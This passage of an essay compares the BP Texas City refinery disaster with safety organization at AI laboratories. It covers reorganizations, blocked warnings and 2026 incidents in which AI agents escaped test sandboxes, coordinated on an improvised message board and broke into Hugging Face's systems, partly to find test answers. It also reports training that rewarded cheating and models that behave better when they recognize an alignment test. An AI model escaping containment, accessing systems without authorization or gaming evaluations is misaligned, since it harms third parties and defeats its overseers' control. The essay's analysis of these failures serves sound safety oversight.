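Goals that favor speed are partly documented at Google, xAI and Meta. At OpenAI, the evidence for them is Leike's complaint about products. No source shows whether any of the laboratories also rewards speed, and a copy of one laboratory's bonus formula would be better evidence on that question than memos.

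### How warnings travel

At Texas City people reported many hazards, but the warnings became weaker as they were passed up to London. The closest parallel at an AI laboratory comes from a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leading position. He alleges that Ba rejected the safety mechanisms he proposed for Grok and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond.

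Kim's account is hard to reconcile with what other former employees have said. According to Kim, Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored him. The Decoder quotes a former employee who claimed that Musk deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship. Both accounts, however, describe a company in which safety concerns carried little weight. If Kim is right, Ba's resignation may have removed an obstacle to safety work, even though he was the executive in charge of it.

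Kim lost his job about five months before SpaceX bought xAI, so that merger cannot have caused it. The purchase of X took place six months before he lost his job, but he does not blame that deal in the reported parts of his complaint. Blocked warnings at xAI are partly documented, but no link to either merger has been shown.

There is firmer evidence from OpenAI, although it does not involve a merger. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees had faced the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticize the company. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision, and OpenAI dropped it and released former employees from the agreements. While the terms applied, they discouraged warnings from the people who knew most and no longer had a job to protect.

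Several AI researchers have resigned and explained their fears in public, which BP's supervisors rarely did. One was Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026. Journalists and politicians hear about these warnings quickly, but the laboratory loses an employee who was willing to give them. The public record on the reorganizations at Google and Meta does not show any suppression of warnings.

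### Whether anyone reviewed the changes beforehand

No public document shows that any of the four companies assessed a reorganization for safety before carrying it out. They may have done so privately, since outsiders would not have seen the refinery's own reviews either. But what the companies did disclose raises doubts about how much they had worked out in advance.

Hassabis told his staff that Google's leaders had coordinated over recent months. He expected them to have many questions about what the unit would look like for them, and the leaders had not yet decided who would sit on the Scientific Board. With a task map of the kind HSE recommends, the leaders would have settled who did which safety tasks before the change took effect.

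The SpaceX deal moved faster. Reuters reported that the two companies were discussing it only the week before Musk announced it, and Fortune (2026) reported that industry observers were surprised by how quickly it closed. The announcement did not mention Grok, although some countries had recently blocked the chatbot because it produced sexualized deepfakes of women.

A review would have been most useful for Ba's job. Suppose he had three duties that affected safety: approving the tests before a release, deciding which requests Grok should refuse, and hearing complaints from staff. A new head of research might take over the approvals without knowing about the other two duties. Under the HSE method, the company would have had to list all three and name a successor for each before Ba left.

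Meta had restructured up to four times in six months, too quickly for the follow-up check that HSE advises. Any effect on safety would have been hard to trace to one change, since the next had already begun. OpenAI's Chen did identify a safety problem, the growing difficulty of coordination, and presented the reorganization as the answer. That explains the reason for the reorganization but does not assess what it might break.

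Musk's companies may soon have another opportunity to review who controls the safety of Grok. In October 2026 analysts at Barclays thought that SpaceX and Tesla, his car company, could merge before Tesla's annual meeting, due by 6 December, according to Geo News' *SpaceX stocks drop 2.59% as Barclays flags potential merger before December 6* (2026). The companies had not announced a deal. If they do, there will be time for the review before the shareholders vote.

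### When consolidation helps

A merger could make AI development safer. When Exxon and Mobil merged, Mobil's plants came under Exxon's centralized safety system, and a laboratory with a strong safety team could similarly extend its system to a partner with a weak one. Staff from Brain and DeepMind who had once competed could test the same models to a single standard. A merger also leaves fewer companies racing each other, which could ease the pressure to release models early.

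The argument about racing is the least convincing for these cases. Google ended an internal rivalry to compete harder with other companies. Mergers can also create competitors, as when former xAI employees used their proceeds to found companies. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 new independent AI laboratories in two years, with $23 billion in combined funding. Some, including Sutskever's, made safety their main purpose, so this trend may not be bad for safety, but it shows that a few mergers have not reduced the number of laboratories.

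The case for pooling safety staff is stronger, though it depends on what a company is combining. In a hypothetical merger, two laboratories each have one safety team that misses a certain kind of danger 20 percent of the time, and the larger joint team misses it 10 percent of the time. The danger gets through half as often, and no independent check is lost, because neither team had ever checked the other's models.

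Suppose a single laboratory's researchers check each model, and then an independent safety team checks it again. Each group misses a danger 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it only 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The company then merges the safety team into research, and the combined team misses the danger 10 percent of the time. That is better than either group alone, but two and a half times the miss rate of the two separate checks.

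In practice, two teams in one company make related mistakes because they share data and assumptions, so the loss would be smaller. Integration can also catch problems early, when they are easier to fix. Even so, the example suggests that Google's kind of consolidation, which joined separate organizations, is safer than OpenAI's, which put safety under research. A company could get both early detection and an independent check by placing safety specialists inside research teams and keeping a separate group that reports directly to the chief executive or the board and can refuse a release.

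The table gives the verdict for each mechanism. OpenAI serves as the comparison because it reorganized without a merger.

| Mechanism | Google, 2023 | xAI, 2026 | Meta, 2025 | OpenAI, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer resources for safety work | Not shown | Not shown | Partly documented: hiring pause and job cuts, with unknown effects on safety | Partly documented: Leike's complaint about computing power |
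| Turnover of research and safety leaders | Not shown | Documented: six founders left in six weeks | Partly documented: repeated restructuring | Documented |
| Weak ownership of safety decisions | Not shown | Partly documented: no safety team on the new chart | Not shown | Partly documented: safety reports to research, with disputed effects |
| Goals that favor speed | Partly documented | Partly documented | Partly documented | Partly documented |
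| Pay that favors speed | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Obstacles to warnings | Not shown | Partly documented: Kim's allegations, which predate the SpaceX deal | Not shown | Documented in 2024: exit agreements |
| No safety review of the change | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Direction of the change | Centralized | Unclear after the safety leader left | Centralized AI under one officer; safety unclear | Dispersed some safety teams, then put safety under research |

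## Where the comparison with AI laboratories breaks down

The mechanisms that weakened Texas City could operate at an AI laboratory but do less harm there. Laboratories have growing budgets, replace their models quickly and have little experience of accidents. Several security incidents in 2026, probably the closest AI developers have come to a process accident, can help show how much these differences matter. The companies have published some of what went wrong.

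### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents, which work through long tasks on their own, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the isolation in July and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many were looking for answers to their test problems. They shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised inside a software server the sandboxes could reach. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

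Anthropic began checking its own test records on 23 July. A week later it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced them to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. The earliest, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

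Both companies had run the models without some of their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The tests were a little like a refinery startup, when safety depends more than usual on the people watching.

### What the investigators looked for

Neither company has blamed a merger or a reorganization. OpenAI named three main problems: training that rewarded cheating, internal tests that lacked the safeguards used in its public products, and a poor response to early signs. It was still reviewing the working practices behind that response when it published its account on 26 August.

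This is weak evidence that organization played no part, because the outsiders with access were studying the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered 26 June to 13 July. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The Chemical Safety Board investigated Texas City for two years and set out to find organizational causes.

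Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that OpenAI's technical report contained almost nothing about what its employees had been thinking. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warned that investigators who concentrate on the agents' behavior may end up defending the company. BP's interim report of May 2005 had a similar effect by concentrating on the crew.

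The published record covers earlier warnings much better. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents on the board. They decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July heavy agent activity crashed the server. The security team closed one route the agents had used and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling that incident did not know how significant the message board was. Agents had built a new board by 8 July, and three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

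People in different parts of the company therefore each had part of the same warning. The company repaired the server and restarted the tests without understanding why the server had crashed. BP's restart rule at Grangemouth, which put urgent repairs first, was stricter.

OpenAI promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This suggests that the old rules were unclear or that staff did not follow them.

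OpenAI's account does not mention a deadline. The claim that haste was to blame comes mainly from a lawsuit that California filed on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the attack to a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies. No court had ruled on these allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* appeared.

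OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major laboratory had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The objection has some merit. Anthropic had similar incidents without OpenAI's reorganizations, which makes a cause common to both companies more likely. OpenAI also didn't put its safety teams under a research leader until July, too late to explain why staff misjudged the signs in May and June. Its earlier reorganizations could have contributed, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

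### Rising budgets and short-lived models

BP cut costs at the refinery, whereas AI companies are raising money very quickly. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites a report that the AI industry in California had attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. So someone looking for an absolute cut in AI companies' safety spending would probably find none.

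The share of a laboratory's spending that goes to safety matters more than the amount. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion in one year, 5 percent of it on safety, and $3 billion the next, 3 percent of it on safety. Safety spending rises from $50 million to $90 million, but if the number of models and tests that need watching grows in line with total spending, the laboratory has 40 percent less money to watch each one.

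The companies' responses to the incidents suggest that they had people available. OpenAI moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic assigned 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security. A rich company can correct a staff shortage much faster than Texas City could, if its managers notice it.

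A larger budget does not necessarily mean more time for safety tests. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports and left in 2026, as writing that the company "springs from one launch to the next" without enough care. Florida's attorney general has alleged that OpenAI rushed out its GPT-4o model in 2024 to beat Google and that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Neither claim includes a figure for how long the tests took or should have taken. The difference in budgets therefore changes what an investigator should measure, but pressure on safety work could still take the same form as at Texas City.

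AI laboratories replace their models quickly, which weakens the comparison more. The refinery's equipment decayed over decades, so a manager who postponed a repair could expect to leave before anything broke. At OpenAI, 60 days passed between the first message on the board and the first commands on Hugging Face's machines. Most managers who ignored a warning in May would still have been in the job in July. Short terms therefore give an AI manager much less reason to leave a known danger to a successor.

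But faults in the systems around the models can last much longer. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Replacing the model during those eleven months would not have closed the gap. Safeguards can also become inadequate without wearing out, because each new model is better at getting past them. Training can also preserve bad behavior. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack, and that the training reinforced this behavior.

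### Few standards and few deaths

When the Chemical Safety Board examined Texas City, it could check what people did against federal law and the refinery's own rules. In many cases, people had failed to do things the industry already knew how to do.

AI safety has far fewer settled methods than refinery safety. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehavior this severe, and called the subject "unsettled science". OpenAI had tested its sandboxes, but the agents combined flaws that nobody had known about. An investigator cannot fault a manager for omitting a check that does not exist, so neglect explains part of the AI case much less well than it explains the refinery explosion.

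In other respects, the comparison fits quite well. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from the incident. In a separate test, a model tried to compromise infrastructure less than one-hundredth as often when OpenAI gave it the instructions and controls used with its public chatbot.

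BP could also have learned from 23 earlier deaths at Texas City. OpenAI had no comparable toll, because the harm it described was to computer systems and data, but it did have near misses. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK pointed out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks. Without a shared definition of loss of control, the number cannot show whether control is getting worse or the company is looking harder for failures.

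The lack of deaths at AI laboratories matters less than it might seem, because a company can learn more from a near miss that it investigates properly than from a fatal accident that it handles poorly. BP's managers responded to deaths mainly with stricter work rules, which would not have fixed the splitter's faulty gauge.

The most important difference is the hazard itself. OpenAI's agents looked for weak points and shared what they found, whereas raffinate filled the tower because operators pumped it in. California alleges that about 700 agents took part, according to IBTimes UK. If each of 700 agents independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is about 50 percent (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰). Once one agent posts the method, the others can use it too. A safeguard that looks strong against a single agent may therefore be weak against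 a group.

This makes it risky to copy the engineering side of process safety, such as estimates of how often a barrier will fail. It affects the organizational side much less, because someone still has to read the alert, know whether anyone has seen the same thing before, and have the authority to stop the test.

### The argument over borrowing from older industries

Robinson wants AI companies to work more like airports or nuclear power stations. In an interview for WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he explained that a tired aircraft mechanic can check the wrong box without causing a disaster because other safeguards catch the mistake. He thought OpenAI's practice of releasing successive models and learning from their use, called iterative deployment, had worked well for chatbots but was not rigorous enough for agents. He also urged the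 industry to rely on safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

Altman defended iterative deployment at a New York Times conference, arguing that some risks appear only when people use a system in the real world, Infobae reported. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, found it more frightening to finish a powerful system in isolation and then switch it on. According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, have also compared AI safety to road safety, which improved through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving.

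Cars are a reasonable model for frequent accidents that each harm a few people, because every year supplies plenty of evidence about what works, but they are a poor model for rare and severe accidents, just as counting falls at a refinery reveals little about explosions. The Hugging Face incident involved a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, so a gradual public release would not have prevented it. Brockman's point is harder to dismiss, because a laboratory that never tests a dangerous ability cannot know to guard against it.

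Academic researchers mostly favor borrowing lessons from past accidents, with reservations. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The title phrase comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan and describes how people come to accept departures from the rules because nothing bad has followed, as the Texas City crews did when they routinely filled the splitter past its gauge. The paper finds that the conditions for this drift are acute in AI development. It also argues that the AI industry is less able to learn from failures, because its systems are opaque, developers write their own safety norms, and a large enough failure could leave no chance of recovery. If this is right, Texas City is too hopeful a comparison, since the oil industry was able to change its standards afterward.

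Another reservation is about culture. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on the study of industrial disasters but warns that a company cannot install a safety culture as if it were a component. It describes culture as what lets a junior operator or pilot override a senior one when safety demands it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On paper, this is better than the choice its staff faced on 27 June. Whether it works will depend on how the company treats the first person who halts an expensive run over a false alarm.

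Much of the technical borrowing concerns safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adopts a rule from established safety management that developers should eliminate a hazard if they can and reduce the risk if they cannot. A company running a hacking test could eliminate one hazard by giving the test computers no route to the internet, but it could not eliminate the model's ability to hack, because the test is meant to measure that ability.

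As its example of risk reduction, the paper cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI testing organization, that cut a measure of covert misbehavior by models from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Such figures may be misleading because the latest models may recognize an alignment test and behave better during it, according to Engadget's summary of Robinson's essay. The refinery's level gauge was wrong, but its readings did not improve just because a technician was testing it.

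*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys the field and finds researchers quite optimistic that domestic AI regulation can build on proven frameworks. One of them, Wasil, wants developers to show that their risks stay below set thresholds, as nuclear operators must. This proposal depends on knowing the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes well enough to set a threshold and test against it. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which treats nuclear energy as the closest parallel, concedes that both can seem unclear.

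*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a chemical spill leads fairly directly to illness, whereas the danger of an AI model may lie in what it knows or can do, and the harm depends on later events. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends audits, documentation and redundant defenses from other industries but acknowledges that they can be hard to transfer. These tools look like the safer ones to borrow, because a company can test whether it has a second safeguard without first calculating the chance of a catastrophe.

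### What an outsider would need to see

In 2004, the Texas City refinery announced its best injury rate while leaks rose and overdue safety actions piled up. To detect the same pattern at an AI company, an outsider would need to compare the company's advertised results with the condition of its safeguards. Pre-release test scores could easily become as misleading as the injury rate, given that Anthropic's own checks missed the problem.

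The table lists the most useful evidence and how much of it was public by late November 2026.

| Evidence to look for | Equivalent at Texas City | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of staff and computing power, and the amount per model | Cuts to inspectors and trainers | No regular figures; companies announced some staff moves |
| Time planned and taken for safety tests | Alarm checks that a supervisor cut short | No regular figures; allegations in Florida |
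| Who can stop a test or a release, and whom they report to | No senior refining executive dedicated to process safety | Partly: OpenAI's reporting line is known |
| Safeguards that are off, missing or overdue | Unrepaired gauge; safety actions left open | Partly: Anthropic disclosed its eleven-month gap |
| Losses of control, counted by one definition | Leaks from equipment | Partly: OpenAI's total, without a full list |
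| What staff did about each early warning | Audits and studies from 2001 to 2005 | Partly: OpenAI's account of May to July |
| How managers earn bonuses | Half the formula for cost, a tenth for safety | No |
| Safety reviews of reorganizations | None for the 1999 cost target | No |

Anthropic's regular disclosures are the most useful of these for following a company over time. Its Risk Report comes out every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), so readers can compare editions. Anthropic also publishes goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and notes that many need departments to work together. Shared goals can easily end up with no owner, so it would help if Anthropic named who is responsible for each one and reported which are late.

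But the company still decides what to include. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete records of what the agents did, search the training data and interview staff. Interviews would matter most for finding the Texas City pattern, because the agents' records cannot show why the people on call let a test continue.

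Even a state government has struggled to get this evidence. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The lawsuit may make more of it public. A judge refused to keep BP's internal review of its managers confidential, and a California court could eventually make a similar decision about OpenAI's records. If the two sides settle first, the evidence may stay private.
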